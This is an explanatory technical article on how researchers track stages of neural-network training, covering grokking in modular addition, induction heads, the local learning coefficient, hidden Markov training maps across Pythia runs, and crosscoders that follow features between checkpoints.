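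The same paper finds that pairs of different language models share many interactions, especially those of first and second order. It compares the models only on text for which both assign the highest probability to the same next word, which favours agreement. The models it compares are also fully trained, and its measurements during training are of VGG-16. The two-phase pattern has appeared in several architectures and kinds of data, but Zhang's group and its collaborators ran all of these experiments, so confirmation by other laboratories would strengthen the evidence considerably.

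Interactions fail the test of closure even in the smallest case. They depend only on the function a network computes, so the balanced and unbalanced two-weight networks start with identical interactions, although one initially learns about eight times as fast as the other. Predicting what happens next also requires knowing how the network produces its outputs.

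## Internal progress measures and stages of training

Researchers also build summaries from what happens inside the network. Some require a known mechanism, such as the algorithm a network uses to add numbers. Others use only general properties of the weights, the loss or the internal signals, so researchers can apply them to networks that nobody has yet explained.

### The algorithm behind a sudden jump

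Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means taking the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right but failed on the others for thousands of epochs. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent, a clear case of grokking.

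The group then worked out how the finished network adds. The network turns each number into an angle, as if on a clock face with 113 hours. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113. The network combines the angles for a and b, and gives each possible answer c a score proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The score is highest for the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. With one frequency the margin is tiny, since some wrong answer always scores 0.998 when the right one scores 1. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores about 2.6.

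A weighted sum of these waves accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

They built two progress measures from this. The restricted loss is the loss with only the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies kept, and it is low once the algorithm works. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed. It is low while the network can fit those pairs by memorization and rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

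| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

A circuit here is a set of network parts that together carry out one computation. The circuit for addition formed well before the jump, much as progress on parity problems builds up while the loss stays flat. But what the network had memorised still interfered with its answers to new pairs. During cleanup, weight decay removed the memorised part, because the circuit could solve the task with smaller weights.

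Experiments that varied the training setup support this account. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without weight decay or other regularisation it did not happen on this task. When the network had enough training pairs, the training and test losses fell together.

All-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the abrupt jump here, because the test loss also dropped suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) names such scoring as one possible source of abrupt jumps.

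### Measures found afterwards and measures that warn

The five frequencies came from the finished network, so someone watching the run at epoch 5,000 would have had to guess which ones to keep. Nanda and his co-authors also acknowledge that, although their measures describe progress, they have no general criterion for predicting when the jump will come.

A progress measure need not depend on the finished network if one knows the correct rule beforehand. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) uses a task whose answers form a fixed checkerboard on a 48 by 48 grid, so one can split any checkpoint's outputs into a part that follows the checkerboard and a remainder. This method isn't available for most tasks that people care about, because nobody can write down the rule.

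Nanda and colleagues found similar results with other depths, moduli and amounts of data. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis from modular addition to other group operations, such as combining rotations or reorderings. But networks can learn different algorithms for the same task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues in which transformers learned modular addition by one of two methods, called "Clock" and "Pizza". A progress measure designed for one may be misleading when applied to the other.

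Some newer measures require no analysis of the task. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports measures that reveal hidden progress on parity, modular addition and group operations, though by its own account they provide less information about the algorithm the network is learning. *ILDR* (2026) reviews older candidates and finds that most of them change late. The overall size of the weights, for example, typically shifts at or after the jump. In Nanda and colleagues' run, however, the sum of squared weights was already falling during circuit formation and fell faster during cleanup, so how early this signal comes depends on which of the two changes one counts.

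Curvature may give more warning. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) summarises an earlier study of modular arithmetic, in which the curvature at right angles to the main direction of movement rose 10- to 1,000-fold, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalised. In the same study, suppressing the part of the gradient at right angles to the main direction prevented grokking, but boosting the curvature did not make grokking happen sooner. The rise in curvature was therefore an early sign of generalisation in those runs, but not enough to cause it. To rely on it as a warning, one would also need to know how often it occurs in runs that never generalise.

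### Induction heads

Grokking experiments use small artificial tasks. In language models, the best-known mechanism that researchers have followed through training is the induction head, a type of attention head. Each attention layer of a transformer contains several heads, each of which gathers information from other positions in the text according to its own pattern.

Suppose a text mentions the name "Dursley", which a model might split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "D" and raises the probability of "urs". It can do this with any tokens, including those of a name that never appeared in the training data. In a standard transformer, this takes two heads in different layers. The first adds information about the previous token to each position. The second, the induction head, attends to a position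 whose previous token matches the current one and copies the token there.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where memorised phrases can't help. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and make that token more likely to be predicted next.

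The group analysed 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve predictions, as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss for natural logarithms) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed about the same. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a small bump there. No change in the learning rate or weight decay was scheduled during that window.

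Individual predictions changed as expected after the window. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, a model became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because they have a common cause. For example, the models may learn at that point to combine their layers, which would make induction heads and other useful mechanisms possible at once. Olsson and colleagues therefore removed heads from small trained models. In models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads.

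They also changed the architecture before training. A head finds a position by comparing its search with a list of numbers there, called a key. The group let each head h mix the key at position j with the one before it:

k_j → σ(α_h)k_j + (1 − σ(α_h))k_{j−1}.

The model learns α_h during training, and σ maps it to a number between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer can match on the preceding token. One-layer models, which otherwise developed little in-context learning, then acquired it, and deeper models acquired it earlier. How early induction heads form therefore depends partly on how easily the architecture can combine neighbouring tokens.

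The evidence is weaker for large models. The group did not remove heads from its full-scale models and had only about 15 checkpoints for each. How the model uses context could also change later, even if the difference between the 50th and 500th tokens stays constant.

### Why attention heads specialise in stages

Later work on simpler tasks suggests why heads take time to specialise. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), all the heads first focused on the positions that mattered most for prediction, and later learned different patterns. This sequence appeared with different optimisers, initial scales and dataset sizes. With little data, models whose training was stopped early used only the most important positions. In a simplified regression model of this process, nearly identical heads move together until one breaks away to learn a new pattern and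 the others compensate. Saad and Solla's student units left their plateau in a similar way.

When a task is known, researchers can sometimes even calculate a stage without a trained network. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) trains models on sentences from an artificial grammar in which symbols expand into pairs or triples. The paper calculates the loss of a predictor that sees only the two tokens before the last one. Such a predictor sometimes mistakes a pair with an unrelated neighbour for a triple. The transformer's loss in the first stage agreed well with this calculation. Later stages followed the rules at successively deeper levels of the grammar. For a simpler version in which every sentence has the same tree structure, Cagnetta and colleagues (2024) also give the amount of data each stage needs.

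### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) can be used without a known grammar or algorithm, which nobody has for most of what a language model learns. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function.

Take a minimum of the loss and a small tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks approximately as

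V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the LLC. Here are some examples with two parameters:

| Loss near the minimum | LLC | Volume left when ε falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 1/100 |
| x² (y has no effect) | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| x²y⁴ | 1/4 | about 1/3 |

The LLC is roughly half the number of directions that affect the loss, because a direction in which the loss rises quadratically contributes ½ and a direction with no effect contributes nothing. Steepness doesn't change the contribution, since x² and 100x² give the same exponent. At each end point of the two-weight network, only one direction changes the product ab, so both have an LLC of ½ even though their sharpness differs.

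No one can measure such a volume directly in millions of dimensions. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use an estimator by Lau and colleagues that lets the weights wander around a checkpoint w. Each step follows a minibatch gradient downhill, adds random noise, and pulls the weights a little way back towards w. The estimate is

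λ ≈ nβ(average loss during the walk − loss at w),

where nβ sets the strength of the gradient relative to the noise. The formula works because, if the pull is weak, the noise raises the loss by an average of 1/(2nβ) in each quadratic direction. Multiplying by nβ turns this into ½. A quartic direction, such as x⁴, gives ¼.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. They placed a boundary between stages wherever the LLC briefly levelled off or changed direction, then looked for changes in the network that coincided with each stage.

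| Training steps | Changes in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common longer sequences and starts to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | First-layer heads increasingly attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | The group found no major change |

The heads that would make up the induction circuit began to connect during the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed it. The LLC fell during the third stage, which suggests that the network became simpler in some respect as the circuit formed. The group does not know exactly how it became simpler.

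The second network, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It ignored the examples at first, then learned to use them. In two later stages it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, while the LLC fell. Many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero, so other parameters stopped affecting the output, which may explain part of the fall. Hessian-based curvature measures did not detect three of the four stage boundaries.

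The stages recurred with different seeds. All five runs of the regression model had the same five stages. All five language-model runs had the first four, but in three of them the last stage split further.

LLC estimates made during training may be unreliable. The theory defines the LLC at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is not at one. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates by using a strong enough pull towards the checkpoint, but they have no theory of why this works. The estimate can also diverge if the sampler's gradient steps are too large, or fail to settle in time if they are too small. If the pull is too weak, the sampler drifts to weights with lower loss. Settings that work at the end of training can fail near the beginning.

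The boundaries also depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, whether time is measured on a linear or logarithmic scale, and how flat the curve must be to count as level. Once researchers fix these choices, a program can find the stages automatically, but other reasonable choices might give different stages.

The results also do not show that a change in the LLC causes the network to develop, a question the group leaves to future work. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most of the evidence comes from matching transitions to known events after training, and nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition in advance.

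### Maps of training from weight statistics

Another way to find stages is to combine many crude measurements. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and spread. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which treats training as movement among a few hidden states. Each state produces its own typical range of statistics, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The method assumes this random version of closure without proving it. The result is a "training map", a diagram of the states and the moves between them.

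The group trained 40 networks with different seeds on each task. On Nanda and colleagues' modular addition task, some runs generalised thousands of epochs before others, and the map had several branches. On the fast route, the weights shrank moderately, by 1.68 standard deviations. On slower routes, they first shrank by less (0.59) or more (2.08).

The share of time a run spent in each state accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in when it generalised. Hu and colleagues point out that this is not a forecast. Some of the fit may also be automatic, because a run that generalises late must spend longer in the states before generalisation.

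All 40 training runs of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 followed a single path. Removing batch normalisation and the residual connections made the path fork. Runs on the slow branch needed about 7,260 steps on average to reach the accuracy threshold, compared with about 3,530 on the fast branch. For a transformer trained on modular addition, adding layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a layer, and using smaller minibatches removed the branches and made training converge about 30 times faster.

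The forks therefore came from the training recipe rather than the task. But the experiments changed the whole recipe, not just the route through the map, so they don't show that passing through a slow state causes the delay.

### Fifty language-model runs

To test whether such stages recur in larger models, researchers need many runs of the same training setup. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to Pythia, a set of openly available language models, bringing the total to ten seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run took 143,000 steps, and the new runs provide about 7,000 checkpoints.

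Accuracy began to improve at around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, across seeds and model sizes. This is close to when Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. The group also cites Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found that several kinds of circuit emerged in Pythia models between 2 and 10 billion tokens, regardless of model size. These included induction heads, heads that move names to where they are needed, and heads that suppress copying.

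Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read information such as parts of speech and sentiment from the models' internal representations. The classifiers' scores rose and levelled off in nearly the same way in models of all sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99 between the curves. However, all the runs shared a training recipe, and the representations changed at a rate that roughly followed the learning-rate schedule. Some of the common timing may therefore come from the schedule, and we can't tell from these runs whether the stages would keep their timing under a different one.

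Models that went through the same stages still gave different answers. From step 10,000 onwards, the agreement between two models trained from different random seeds was about 0.5 on multiple-choice questions, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both of models with 410 million parameters. Their loss spiked and their accuracy suddenly dropped. The group fitted hidden Markov models with five states and found that both runs entered one state early and never made the usual move to the next. Both runs departed from the usual sequence of states long before their accuracy dropped.

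The map also carried over between model sizes. A hidden Markov model fitted to the runs with 31, 70 or 160 million parameters could label the checkpoints of the largest models. A regression on the number of checkpoints in each state then accounted for 96 or 97 per cent of the variance in final accuracy. With the map from the smallest models, the regression accounted for only 18 per cent.

The high figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the regression covers only ten runs and has four free predictors (the five counts have a fixed total). Four random predictors would explain about 44 per cent of the variance on average. Most of the variance also comes from the two outliers, so a map can explain much of it just by separating them from the other eight runs. For the smaller sizes, each with its own map, the share of variance explained ranged from 3 to 75 per cent.

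Van der Wal and colleagues needed data from at least the first 120,000 of each run's 143,000 steps, or 84 per cent of training, to predict final accuracy reliably. A map that showed trouble earlier would let engineers stop a bad run and save the remaining computation.

### Following features between checkpoints

Weight statistics can separate a bad run from a good one but do not show what either has learned. A crosscoder gives more detail by using a dictionary of features that several checkpoints share. It represents the checkpoints' activations on the same text with a small number of active features. Each feature has a separate direction in each checkpoint's activations, so researchers can recognise it even if training has rotated or moved it.

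*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trains crosscoders on pairs and triplets of Pythia checkpoints. It estimates how much each feature affects the model's performance on a task at each checkpoint, then compares the checkpoints' shares of the total effect. In a comparison of checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, a feature that responds to the fragment "-ists", as in "elitists", had shares of 45, 41 and 14 per cent, so its influence was mainly early. A feature for "man" had shares of 52, 1 and 46 per cent. It almost stopped mattering and later became important again, which comparing only the first and last checkpoints would not have shown.

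During training, features for particular fragments gave way to features for broader groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This continued after accuracy had levelled off, so the features, like the progress measures for addition, revealed changes that the accuracy curve did not.

The dictionary reconstructs the signals imperfectly, but well enough to be useful. Replacing the real signals with the reconstructions usually raised the loss by less than 0.2 nats, and results were similar across three seeds. An engineer would still consider that a large increase, since Luo and colleagues' improved learning-rate schedule lowered the loss by only a little over 0.02. The part of the signals that the dictionary misses could contain features that matter.

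The feature names are also interpretations, which researchers base on the texts that activate each feature most. A crosscoder learns from all its checkpoints together, so one that includes the final checkpoint can't be built until the run has finished.
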